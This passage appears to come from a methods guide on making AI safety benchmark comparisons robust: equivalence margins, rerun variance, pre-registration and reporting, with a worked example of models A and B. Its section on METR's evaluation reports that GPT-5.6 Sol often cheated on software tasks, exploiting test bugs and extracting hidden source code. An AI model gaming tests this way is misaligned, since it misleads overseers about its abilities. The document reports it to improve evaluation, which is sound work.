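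The usual method runs two one-sided tests. One assumes that the true change is −5 or lower, and the other assumes that it is 5 or higher:

z_L = (D + 5)/SE and z_U = (D − 5)/SE

The team concludes that the change is inside the margin only if it can reject both assumptions at the 5% level. For the strict judge, z_L is 0.65 (p = 0.26), so a change of −5 is still plausible. For the longer limit, z_L is 6.6 and z_U is −9.8, so the team can reject both.

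Each test allows a 5% error at one end, so the matching interval is 90%, not 95%. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the test and the interval as two ways of expressing the same decision. Its example compares heart rates, with a margin of 3 beats per minute. With two small groups, the difference was not significant (p = 0.28), but neither was the equivalence test, so the data were inconclusive. With many more measurements, the difference was still not significant, and the groups were equivalent.

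An equivalence test has no verdict for "larger than the margin". Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, recommend a method that adds one. They keep the 90% interval for showing that an effect is inside the margin but require a 95% interval for showing that it is outside, since an effect that is really inside could be mistaken for a large positive one or a large negative one. (Their general formulas swap the labels of the two intervals, but the percentages in the text are right.)

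The stricter version matters most when the margin is narrow compared with the standard error. When the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 3 or less, a mistake in the wrong direction is so unlikely that the 90% interval keeps the risk of a false "dependent" verdict to about 5%. The new benchmark narrowly meets even the stricter version, because its 95% interval for D runs from −17.0 to −5.04, just beyond the 5-point margin.

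### Why a threshold needs its own rule

A change inside the margin can still move a rate above a limit. Suppose a more lenient definition of "harmful help" raises A's rate from 20% to 23% and B's from 28% to 31%. The gap between them stays the same, and the 90% interval for each increase is 1.5 to 4.5 points, which is inside the margin of 5 points. But B's rate is now above the limit of 30%.

For a threshold claim, the team should compare the rate itself with the limit under every specification. B meets the limit if the whole 90% interval is below 30%, and exceeds it if the whole interval is above 30%. Otherwise the result is undetermined. The team can claim that B meets the limit regardless of the judge only if B meets it under every judge tested.

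Under this rule, B's result is undetermined with both judges, so the change of judge didn't turn a pass into a failure. B's interval ran from 24.3% to 31.7% before the change and from 27.2% to 34.8% after it. With 400 requests, B could have at most 105 harmful replies (26.25%) and still clearly meet the limit. A model whose rate of harmful replies moved from 22% to 25% would clearly meet it with both judges.

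The two rules measure different things, so the team may need both. A rate that moves from 29.9% to 30.1% crosses the limit because it was already close, even though changing the judge made little difference.

### How large a change should count?

The margin should come from the decision the benchmark result will inform. Suppose A costs more to run, and a company would pay the extra only if B gave at least 3 more harmful replies per 100 harmful requests. If a pilot study suggests a gap of about 8 points, the gap could shrink by up to 5 points without changing the decision. But if the gap in the main result is 5 points, it could shrink by only 2, so a margin of 5 would be too large.

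A team can also set the margin by working out how large a change would be needed to explain the result. Tomek and colleagues imagine a drug that halves a muscle's force, perhaps by making the muscle more acidic. Earlier work suggests that this would take a change of about 0.3 pH units, so they set the margin at 0.1. If the measured change is reliably smaller than 0.1 units, acidity can't be the whole explanation. By the same reasoning, a team needs a margin well below 8 points to show that the judge didn't create an 8-point gap.

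Percentage points work poorly for very safe models. An increase of 5 points takes B from 28% to 33%, but it takes another model from 2% to 7%, which is more than three times as many harmful replies. A ratio may be better for such models. When drug regulators compare two versions of a medicine, they require the 90% interval for the ratio of the average measurements to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. For a rate of 2%, those limits would be 1.6% and 2.5%, and showing that a change stays within them would take a very large number of requests.

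When nobody can say which effects matter, Lakens suggests setting the margin at the smallest effect that the study has enough data to test. This is practical for psychologists with a fixed budget, but it is a bad rule for safety benchmarks because using a smaller sample would let a study treat larger effects as negligible. For a check like the one with the strict judge, the margin would be about 4.5 points with 400 requests and about 9 points with 100.

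Copying a margin from another study is also risky. Isager and Fitzgerald warn against standard values for "small" effects and prefer evidence specific to the question, such as a survey of the people who will use the result. Gringras used a margin of 2 points and Potraghloo and colleagues used 3, but neither is necessarily right for A and B.

### What changes when nothing changes

The margin should also be larger than the usual difference between identical reruns. If reruns of the primary specification often differ by 3 points, a margin of 2 would flag differences that occur even when the judge and output length limit stay the same.

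To find this lower limit, the team can repeat the primary specification several times and calculate s, the standard deviation of the gap across runs. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of s√2, so about 95% of such differences are smaller than 2.8·s. If s is 1 point, the margin should be at least 2.8 points. The team should also apply the three-way rule to two identical runs. If the verdict isn't "not dependent", the margin is too narrow or the sample is too small.

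Some variation comes from the computers that run the target model. As with judges, the batch in which a server processes a request can slightly change the arithmetic, which may be enough to turn a refusal into an answer. Evaluators rarely control the batches, so they can differ between two runs with the same settings.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured the effect by giving the same model the same prompts under different batch conditions at temperature zero. In tests of three small models, 0.51% of the labels on safety prompts changed, compared with 0.14% on tests of knowledge and reasoning. A manual review of 63 changed cases found that the model's behaviour had changed in only 17. In most of the others, the automatic scorer had changed the label because of a reworded refusal or something similar. Kadadekar puts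 the corrected rate at about 0.16%, though only one person did the review.

A larger test of 15 models found changes in 0% to 2.39% of each model's safety labels. These figures come from automatic scoring, so they may also be too high. At the highest rate, about 10 of 400 labels would change. If A and B both had that rate and every change moved the gap in the same direction, the gap would move by 4.8 points, just inside the margin. A much smaller shift is more likely, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Across the 15 models, 159 replies went from compliance to refusal and 81 went from refusal to compliance.

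A team that runs its own models may be able to remove this source of variation by using a setting that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch. When Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had changed before, 22 changed again with the standard software and none changed with this setting. The test covered only three small models on one type of chip, so the result may not hold for other models or chips.

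Kadadekar also tested whether it matters which other requests are in the batch, and found no overall effect. But the test could reliably detect only changes of 4.7 points or more, so the result doesn't support a "not dependent" verdict for a team with a margin of 3 points. Elsewhere in the paper, average rates for different types of safety training were only 0.28 points apart, well inside that margin, but with only 15 models Kadadekar reports "no detectable association" and does not claim equivalence.

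### When reruns vary much more

Random sampling adds to the variation that batch effects cause between runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, received different labels across five random seeds at temperature zero, and about 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. These are changes to the labels of individual prompts, so the overall rates moved much less.

Scores for automated agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can vary so much between runs that a 5-point margin is useless for a single run. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of the same 95 tasks, which test how well an agent uses software tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. By the calculation above, two such runs could differ by about 15 points. The agent took a different route each time, and the judge wrote new scoring criteria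 for each run.

Averaging several runs reduces this variation. If each specification gets m runs, the lower limit for the margin falls to 2.8·s/√m. With s at 5.4 points, the team would need nine runs of each specification to use a margin of 5. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports that, for models with their safety training intact, safety scores from a single run were typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average of nine runs was 0.9 points away. These figures overstate the improvement because the ten-run average includes the runs being compared with it.

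The alternative specification also needs repeat runs, since its results may vary by a different amount from run to run. In Yorke's experiment, rerunning the default judge changed the outcome (a win for either side or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts. For a judge that gave only a verdict, the figure was 5.6%.

This matters most for claims about individual replies, such as which ones need human review. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, the outcome changed on 26.9% of prompts, but rerunning the same two configurations changed it on an average of 20.3%. Only the difference of 6.7 points (calculated before rounding) is evidence that the instructions had an effect.

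### Ten checks at once

The more checks a team runs, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

For the three-way rule, this is a worst case in which every true change is exactly 5 points. If the true changes are close to zero, a false "dependent" verdict is much rarer because, with the standard error of the strict-judge check, D would have to be more than about 7.5 points from zero. Checks that reuse the same replies are also not independent, which usually makes the combined risk smaller than 40%.

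The simplest correction is to divide the 5% one-sided error rate by the number of checks. For ten checks, each rate becomes 0.5%, so the team uses a 99% interval to decide whether a result is dependent. Even correcting for only the three checks on A and B would widen the benchmark's interval to about −17.5 to −4.5 and change the verdict to undetermined.

A team may reasonably decide not to correct for multiple comparisons, because a false flag adds an unnecessary caveat to a safety result, while a missed one leaves readers too confident in it. But readers then need to know how many checks the team ran, since one flag among 20 checks is weaker evidence than one among three.

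The claim that *every* check passed needs no such correction. If it is false, at least one choice changes the result by more than the margin, and that choice has at most a 5% chance of passing its check by mistake. Adding more checks can't raise this risk, because they all have to pass. Isager and Fitzgerald use the same reasoning to explain why an equivalence test needs no correction for its two one-sided tests.

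If every check must pass, a sound result becomes less likely to pass as the number of checks grows. Suppose no choice has any effect and each check has an 89% chance of showing this. If the checks are independent, all three will pass 70% of the time, but all ten will pass only 31% of the time. A team that plans ten checks therefore needs more requests, or it should expect some undetermined verdicts.

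### What small samples do to the verdicts

With few requests, almost every verdict is "undetermined". The table assumes that relabelling changes the gap on 9.5% of requests, as it did with the strict judge. The last two columns show the chance of a "not dependent" verdict when the true change is zero and when it is −3 points, which is also inside the margin.

| Requests | Half-width of the 90% interval (points) | No true change | True change of −3 |
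|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 3.6 | 48% | 21% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 89% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | over 99% | 66% |
| 4,000 | 0.8 | over 99% | 99% |

With 100 requests, the interval is wider than the margin, so the conclusion can't count as independent of the choice even if D is exactly zero. It could still count as dependent, but only if the observed change were larger than about 10 points.

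The number of requests needed for an 80% chance of passing, when there is no true change, is approximately

n = 8.6·σ²/Δ²

Here Δ is the margin and σ is the standard deviation of the change across requests. For the strict judge, σ is 31 points, so the team needs about 330 requests. To have an 80% chance of passing ten independent checks, it would need about 590.

Testing a change of benchmark takes many more requests, because the two benchmarks contain different requests and their sampling errors don't cancel. With a paired standard error of 2.1 points on 400 requests, as in the earlier example, the team would need about 1,200 requests on each benchmark. HarmBench and StrongREJECT are both much smaller, so comparing them could show that the gap depends on the benchmark but would almost never show that it doesn't.

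More data may not settle a change that is close to the margin. For the strict judge, D is −4, which is 1 point from the margin. The team would need about 2,500 requests to narrow the interval to −5 to −3, and D would have to stay at −4.

The team therefore has to decide what to do when a check remains undetermined. *SURE*, by Han, Jung and Lee, proposes a procedure for reviewing updates to public-facing models that can end in release, block or escalation. A team could likewise escalate an undetermined result to someone with the authority to pay for more requests, order human labels or accept a weaker claim. For A and B, human labels on the 38 requests where the strict judge changed the gap would probably help more than another 2,000 requests, because the labels would show which judge was right.

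## How can the rule be fixed before the results are seen?

A team fixes the rule by publishing a dated plan before it has any results. If it has already seen the results, it could choose the margin that gives the verdict it prefers and find a reasonable argument for it. For example, the strict judge changed the gap between A and B by −4 points, with a 90% interval of −6.5 to −1.5. Under the three-way rule, that result is "not dependent" with a margin of 7 points, "undetermined" with a margin of 5 and "dependent" with a margin of 1.

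A team can also choose which alternatives to report. If it has tried six judges, it can present only the three that agree as its sensitivity analysis. This is a form of *p-hacking*, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that ordinary pre-registration protects less well against p-hacking when the data come from language models. In a clinical trial, researchers register their plan before the data exist, but a team using a released model can run the whole analysis privately before registering.

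### What the plan has to name

The plan starts with the claim and the primary specification, including the model versions, judge prompt, cutoff and output-length limit. It then lists the alternatives, with a reason for each, and states the margin and the rule. The team should also decide how to treat replies that don't fit the scoring procedure, because such replies can change the direction of a result.

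In Gringras's study, for example, the scoring program couldn't read 1.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's direct multiple-choice answers and 3.4% of its answers under ReAct, a set-up that lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools. ReAct lowered the share of safe answers by 1.6 points if unreadable answers are counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if they are left out.

Finally, the plan needs the conclusion that the team will publish if a check fails. Without it, a team that dislikes a judge's results can decide afterwards that the judge was unsuitable. A short plan for A and B might look like this:

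| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | B gives harmful help on more of these requests than A. |
| Primary specification | 400 requests, one reply each at default settings, 512 tokens, original judge. The result is B's rate minus A's, with a paired 95% interval. |
| Alternative judges | One from another model family, because its errors may differ, and one that requires complete instructions, because users may care only about those. |
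| Alternative limits | 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, because some replies don't finish within 512. No shorter limits, because the strict judge can't assess instructions that stop halfway. |
| Alternative benchmark | 300 other harmful requests, after removing any that match the first 400 in meaning. |
| Margin | 5 points. The company would pay extra for A if the gap were at least 3 points, and a pilot on other requests suggested about 8. |
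| Rule | Three-way rule for the five single changes. The other 12 combinations go on a specification curve. |
| Unfinished replies | Judge the text as it stands and count the unfinished replies for each model. If more than 2% are unfinished at 2,048 tokens, report the bounds too. |
| Unreadable verdicts | Run the judge once more with the same settings, then ask a person. If more than 2% are unreadable, use the named reserve judge. |
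| If a check finds dependence | Add the choice to the claim, as in "on this benchmark". If judges with the same definition of harm disagree, collect human labels and use those. |
| If a check is undetermined | Report that the data couldn't settle it, and don't call the result robust to that choice. |

The second benchmark is too small to show that the gap doesn't depend on the benchmark. The team should also state this in the plan, so that nobody later presents an "undetermined" verdict as a surprise or as reassurance.

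### Rules written after the first results

Teams often write part of their plan after they have some results. Potraghloo and colleagues did this when they tested whether a faster way of running mixture-of-experts models weakens refusals. The method uses about two-thirds of the usual experts for each token. They compared seven models with and without it on 472 requests, each in a plain version and two attack versions. They named the 21 comparisons, one for each model and version, as their confirmatory tests. Llama Guard 3 was the main judge and the HarmBench classifier the second. A change counted as equivalent to zero if its 90% interval lay within ±3 points.

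The table shows how the harmful-response rate changed under one of the attacks, called refusal suppression.

| Model | Llama Guard 3 (points) | HarmBench classifier (points) | Human labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +18.4 | +16.5 | +13.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +6.6 | +5.3 | +2.5 |
| OLMoE | +9.5 | +8.3 | – |
| Ling-lite | +0.8 | −4.7 | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.6 | 0.0 | – |
| Qwen3-30B | −4.2 | −2.5 | – |
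| Moonlight | −5.3 | −6.4 | – |

With Llama Guard 3 as judge, the first three increases are statistically significant after correcting for 21 tests, and the second judge's results support all three. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell by less than 2 points for those models, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Two human annotators labelled 587 replies without knowing which version of a model had written each one. These included every pair from Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on which Llama Guard 3 had changed its verdict under this attack. Most of the difference between 18.4 and 13.6 points comes from the definition of harm, since the 13.6 figure includes only clearly harmful replies and adding partial answers raises it to 17.0. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the conclusion depends on the definition, because the increase is 4.7 points with partial answers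 (p = 0.007) and 2.5 without them (p = 0.088). A plan for human labels should therefore specify in advance whether partial answers count as harmful.

Potraghloo and colleagues chose the 21 tests and the margin after the first two models had run. Those two must have been Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, because their increases are significant in the full set but absent from the separate results for the five later models. The study's largest effect therefore comes from a model that had run before the researchers wrote the rule.

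To address this, they also report the 15 tests on the later models alone. OLMoE's increase remains significant, and so do Ling-lite's 6.8-point increase under the other attack and the decreases for Moonlight and Qwen3-30B. So the claim that using fewer experts can weaken refusals holds on models tested after the plan was written, but the plan was not written before the 18.4-point result.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had a similar problem with their threshold in *JudgeSense*. They used 880 items from four general tasks to test how often 25 judges changed their verdict when the instruction was reworded. They took each judge's agreement with itself across two wordings and subtracted its agreement with itself when the wording stayed the same.

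Before the main run, they fixed this measure and a rule that an effect exists if its interval excludes zero. They now consider that rule weak because, with enough data, any difference in how a judge responds to two wordings will pass it, however small. The more useful standard was a loss of at least 0.02, or 2 percentage points of agreement. They set it after seeing the first judge's results, so they call it "declared" rather than pre-registered.

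Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of summaries, 5.7 when they checked facts, 4.5 when they chose the better reply and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant passage. All four losses clear the threshold if the 25 judges are treated as independent. But the judges come from eight vendors, and models from the same vendor may share training data and methods. Grouping the judges by vendor makes the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times as large, and then only the losses for coherence and fact-checking clear the threshold.

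The late choice of threshold matters for the fact-checking result, because the published means and standard errors show that the loss clears a threshold of 0.02 but would not clear 0.03. The loss on coherence would clear 0.03 easily, so readers can trust that result without knowing when the researchers chose the threshold.

Grouping judges by vendor also responds to a mistake in an earlier version of the study, which used three judges from one vendor and concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. With 25 judges, the two mattered about equally, and Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the claim. Registering the earlier analysis wouldn't have prevented the mistake, since a team can register a plan with three closely related judges. The reasons for including each alternative therefore matter as much as registering the plan before the results are seen.

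### Starting again with new requests

A team that has already explored its data can still run a confirmatory test on new requests. Potraghloo and colleagues did this for their remedy, SafeStart, which uses all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, then fewer. They had developed it on the original 472 requests, so good results on those might partly reflect design choices that happened to suit them.

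They therefore collected 889 requests from two other datasets and removed near-duplicates. They fixed the analysis on 28 October 2026, before generating any replies to these requests. SafeStart would pass on a model if the upper end of the 90% interval for the change in the model's harmful-response rate was below 3 percentage points. This is a *non-inferiority test*, the one-sided version of an equivalence test. It suits a remedy because only an increase in harmful responses would be a problem. They also listed the secondary analyses and committed to reporting all of them.

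| Model | Change with fewer experts throughout (points) | Change with SafeStart (points) | Non-inferior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +21.4 | +0.6 | Yes |
| OLMoE | +10.3 | +0.8 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +5.8 | +2.6 | No |

The last row shows why the rule had to be set before the results were seen. All three estimates for SafeStart are below 3 points, so without a rule the researchers could have written that every change was within the margin. But the data for DeepSeek-V2-Lite can't exclude an increase of 3 points or more, so the abstract claims success on two of the three models.

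A comparison added later pools the three models. With SafeStart, the harmful-response rate was 0.3 points higher than in an ordinary rerun of the original models, with a 95% interval of −0.7 to 1.3. This is encouraging, but the paper labels the comparison as an addition, so it doesn't replace the failed test.

The paper also prints a hash of the analysis script, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Readers can use it to check that a released script is the one the paper describes. The hash doesn't prove when the script was written, so a team that wants to prove the script came first should post the hash publicly before generating any replies.

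### When the study departs from the plan

Before collecting the data, Gringras registered hypotheses, scoring rules and a margin of ±2 points on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. The study departed from this plan in several ways, and a log with nine entries lists most of them.

| Planned | What happened |
|---|---|
| 500 questions on sycophancy | The questions tested factual knowledge about AI. Gringras registered replacements in an addendum and kept the originals as a control. |
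| A regression with a separate baseline for each question | Gringras used a simpler regression that allows for related answers to the same question. |
| A limit of 1,024 tokens for direct answers and 2,048 for the other set-ups | A configuration error set the limit to 1,024 for all of them. |
| Five models | Gringras added a sixth, Mistral Large 2, before unblinding. |
| A language model as judge for XSTest and OR-Bench | An earlier version of the paper used a keyword-based detector. The current version uses the planned judge. |
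| A follow-up on new questions, with statistical tests | The follow-up reused old questions, and Gringras reports only descriptive results. |

The new regression affects the odds ratios and p-values but not the main differences in percentage points, which are calculated directly from the observed rates. The wrong token limit is a more serious departure because it may have affected some models much more than others. On XSTest and OR-Bench, the last call used at least 1,000 tokens in 42% of Gemini's logged responses and in under 2% of GPT-5.2's.

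Registering the sycophancy questions fixed which ones Gringras would use, but didn't ensure that they measured sycophancy. One was whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism, a factual question with no user opinion to agree with. Reading a few dozen of the questions first would probably have exposed the problem.

Gringras still registered the ±2-point margin before seeing the results, so readers know it wasn't chosen to fit them. The 90% intervals for the small average losses under ReAct and the multi-agent set-up run from about −1.2 to −0.3 and from −1.4 to −0.3 points, both inside that margin.

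Registering the predictions also kept the failed ones visible. Of four predictions about particular benchmarks, the data confirmed only one, that the multi-agent set-up would reduce sycophancy. Another, that no set-up would change the TruthfulQA score, failed because map-reduce lowered the score sharply. Without a registered list, a researcher could have left out the failed predictions or presented the lower TruthfulQA score as expected.

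The planned judge mattered too, because some exploratory findings reverse under the keyword detector. Gringras switched scorers after seeing the results, but switched to the one named in the plan, so readers have less reason than usual to suspect that the results influenced the choice.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose a way to stop researchers from trying out the analysis before they register it. Researchers would develop their procedure on current models, register it along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model didn't exist when they registered the procedure, they couldn't have tuned the procedure to it.

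To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues checked how often language models gave a false result on two questions with known answers. In one task, models looked for AI-written texts among 100 peer reviews from 2020, all of which the researchers assume people wrote. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories in each pair. The second day should have fewer calories about half the time. A result counted as false if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

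They ran 11 configurations, with different prompts and settings, on models from four companies. They then counted how often a configuration that gave a false result on one model did not give one on the next.

| Test | False results | Not repeated on the next model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% |
| Their own registered run, both tasks | 7 | 6 | 85.7% |

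The plan for the registered run was published on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. The seven false results are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval for the peer reviews alone runs from 53.5% to 87.5%.

The food diary figure probably overstates the protection against deliberate tuning. If the true rate is 50%, chance gives 53 or more out of 100 about 31% of the time, so many of the false results may have been luck. In the published table, 24% of all usable results were false, and the share was 27% among results that followed a false one with the same configuration. A false result on one model therefore barely made one more likely on the next, and testing the same model on new diaries might also have exposed many of the errors.

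In the example of A and B, the targets already exist, so the future model would be a judge. The team would name the eligible companies, exclude small models, and require a minimum accuracy on replies that people had already labelled. The first model to qualify would become the second judge. This would stop the team from choosing a judge or tuning its prompt to protect the 8-point gap, though the new judge might still share the first one's mistakes.

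### Objections to planning in advance

A plan written before the data are seen can fit them badly, as Gringras's choice of sycophancy questions shows. But a plan can include conditions, such as "if more than 10% of replies are unfinished at 512 tokens, use 1,024 for both models". If an unforeseen problem arises, the team can depart from the plan and explain why. It should also report the planned analysis if it can still run it, so readers can see whether the departure changed the conclusion. This is weaker than following the plan but better than not registering one, because readers of an unregistered study can't tell which choices came after the results.

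Companies also withdraw and update models, sometimes before a planned test is complete. The team should name exact versions, record which version produced each reply, and decide in advance whether to stop or use a named replacement if a model changes or is withdrawn. Gringras needed such records to exclude replies from the wrong version of Gemini. If the team has saved B's replies, it can still run every check on the judge after B is withdrawn, and can check output lengths up to the longest limit used for those replies.

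For tests on future models, Thomas and colleagues recommend registering a group of eligible model families and a rule for skipping models that fail. They discarded any model whose outputs were more than 50% unreadable, a threshold far too lenient for a safety judge. In the period they studied, someone who registered on a random day would have waited only 14.5 days on average for a new model. A team that accepts models from only one company would usually wait longer.

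The most serious objection is that authors can run a pilot, find the configuration that gives the result they want, and then register it. The plan would still predate the main test, but the test would only repeat what they already knew. Pilots should still be allowed, because they reveal broken prompts, unreadable verdicts and limits that are too short. But the main test should use something the pilot couldn't have included, such as new requests or a model released later.

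Even then, a researcher could register whichever configuration looks most likely to give a false result again. Thomas and colleagues simulated two such strategies: choosing the configuration with the strongest false result on the latest model, and choosing the one that had most often given false results before. The false result still disappeared on the next model in at least 60% of cases. When only one company's models were eligible, the figure was at least 50%, though some of those samples were very small.

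A stricter test is useful only if it still detects real effects. Thomas and colleagues checked this by resampling the food diaries to add real effects, so that the second day was lower in calories more often. The next model detected these effects about as often as a second test on the original model did.

For A and B, the simplest safeguard is to run the pilot on 100 requests that are not among the 400. The team can use these to test the judge's prompt, count unfinished replies and estimate the variation between runs. It can then publish the plan before sending either model the 400.

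## How should the checks be reported?

After running its planned checks, the team has to publish more than a benchmark's name and a percentage, because other people need enough detail to repeat or dispute the checks.

### What readers need to repeat a check

| What to report | Example for A and B | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Target models | Exact versions, provider, test dates, system prompt, temperature | Test the same models |
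| Benchmark | Version 1.0, all 400 requests, no exclusions | Send the same requests |
| Judge | Model version, settings, full prompt, rule for "harmful" | Score replies the same way |
| Human labels | Definition of harm, number of labels per model, judge's error rates on each model | See whether the judge treats A and B alike |
| Length | Limit of 512 tokens, judge window of 1,024, 40 of A's replies and 32 of B's cut off | Calculate bounds for the missing text |
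| Missing verdicts | None for A, two for B, both settled by a person | Count them another way |
| Interval | Paired bootstrap over requests, B = 10,000, seed 2026 | Reproduce the endpoints |
| Checks | Every check planned or run, the margin, the plan's date, any departures | See whether the team left anything out |
| Data | Each reply, with every judge's label | Run checks of their own |

The benchmark entry needs a version and a list of exclusions because the name alone doesn't identify the requests. HarmBench has 400 requests, but *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 24 models, lists 321 under the same name.

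The judge's prompt can also vary within a single evaluation. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of risks to children, names its three judge models and reports that all three ran at temperature zero with a shared scoring prompt. That prompt includes retrieved examples, which can differ from one reply to the next, so readers need the examples or the code that selects them to repeat the scoring. The researchers have published their code. They also report that when a second parent relabelled a sample of 30 prompts, the two parents' labels matched 78% of the time.

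The report should give the number of missing verdicts for each model, because they may not be random. Kaiyom and colleagues tried four judges on one model's replies to HarmBench. Three each graded at least 99.8% of the replies, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8% and often refused to grade harmful ones. If a judge refused to grade 40 of B's 112 harmful replies and the team left those out, B's rate would be 72 out of 360, or 20%, the same as A's.

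Readers also need the labels for each request to pair the results. Without pairing, the strict judge's interval for the change in the gap would be more than twice as wide.

### The results table and the headline

For the three checks on A and B that used the three-way rule, the published table might look like this:

| Specification | A | B | Gap (points) | Change in the gap and its 90% interval | Verdict (margin of 5 points) |
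|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 20% | 28% | 8 | – | – |
| Strict judge | 10% | 14% | 4 | −4 [−6.5, −1.5] | Undetermined |
| Limit of 4,096 tokens | 21.5% | 28.5% | 7 | −1 [−2, 0] | Not dependent |
| Second benchmark | 18% | 15% | −3 | −11 [−16, −6] | Dependent |

The table supports this headline: "On the first benchmark, B gave harmful replies to 28% of requests and A to 20% (a gap of 8 points, 95% interval 4 to 12), but B did not look worse on a second benchmark."

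The team can't report that "B is less safe than A, and this result is robust to the choice of judge, output length and benchmark." The claim about the benchmark is false, and the claim about the judge is unsupported because that check was undetermined. The team can say only that raising the output-length limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens didn't change the gap between A and B by more than the team's margin of 5 points.

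The result from the second benchmark belongs in the headline because it changes what the team can claim. A company that planned to pay extra for A if the gap was at least 3 points might do so after reading "28% against 20%", but it would probably hesitate if it knew that A had the higher rate on the other benchmark. People who quote the result will usually copy the headline and omit the appendix.

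A headline can't hold every caveat, so the team could reasonably put every "dependent" verdict in the headline, the other verdicts in a table directly below it, and the full specification curve in an appendix.

The table gives changes in percentage points, along with the rates behind them, because relative changes can be misleading. Kaiyom and colleagues report how much an automated attack lowered each model's safety score on HarmBench, where 1 is the best possible score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by 10.4%, from 0.981 to 0.879, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell by 55.6%, from 0.633 to 0.281. Claude's relative drop was much smaller, but its distance from a perfect score grew more than sixfold, from 0.019 to 0.121, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's about doubled. Readers need the original scores to make both comparisons.

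### When the result depends on how cheating is scored

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). Its estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended heavily on one choice. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model is expected to complete half the time.

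GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task didn't allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
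| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Both estimates that don't use the standard rule put the time horizon above 40 hours, which anyone who saw only the result under the standard rule would have thought very unlikely. The interval doesn't include the uncertainty about how to treat cheating.

Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several especially informative long tasks, so it isn't a neutral compromise. Counting them as failures can also mislead, because a cheating attempt provides little evidence of whether the model could have completed the task honestly.

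METR reported all three estimates in its summary and said it didn't consider any of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Readers can therefore see that the conclusion doesn't depend on the time horizon and that some of the evidence came from the developer.

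The post also says that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it. METR says that their review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. A report on A and B should likewise state who paid for the work and who could have stopped its publication.

METR reports that the detected rate of cheating was higher than for any public model it had tested with the same software, but it doesn't give the number of cheating attempts. A reader who defines cheating more narrowly therefore can't recalculate the result.

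OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a similar case with an earlier model, GPT-5.4. METR's initial estimate of about 13 hours fell to about 6 after people reviewed the successful attempts and disqualified those that had exploited shortcuts. OpenAI recommends showing readers which successes the evaluators disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision.

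Developers face the same problem in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below "High" in AI self-improvement. A category doesn't show how close a model came to the threshold. When a category depends on a measurement, readers need the measured value, its interval and the category that each alternative analysis would give.

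### What the guidance asks for

*HELM Safety* was an early attempt to standardise safety testing. Kaiyom and colleagues ran every model on the same five benchmarks. They named the two judges used for four of them, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and averaged the judges' scores for each reply. The post introducing the project gives no confidence intervals or output-length limit.

Averaging the judges' scores also hides their disagreements. If one judge gives B a rate of 28% and a stricter judge gives it 14%, the average is 21%, which matches neither judge's definition of harm. The two judges in *HELM Safety* were also among the 24 models it tested, so readers would want to see each judge's scores separately.

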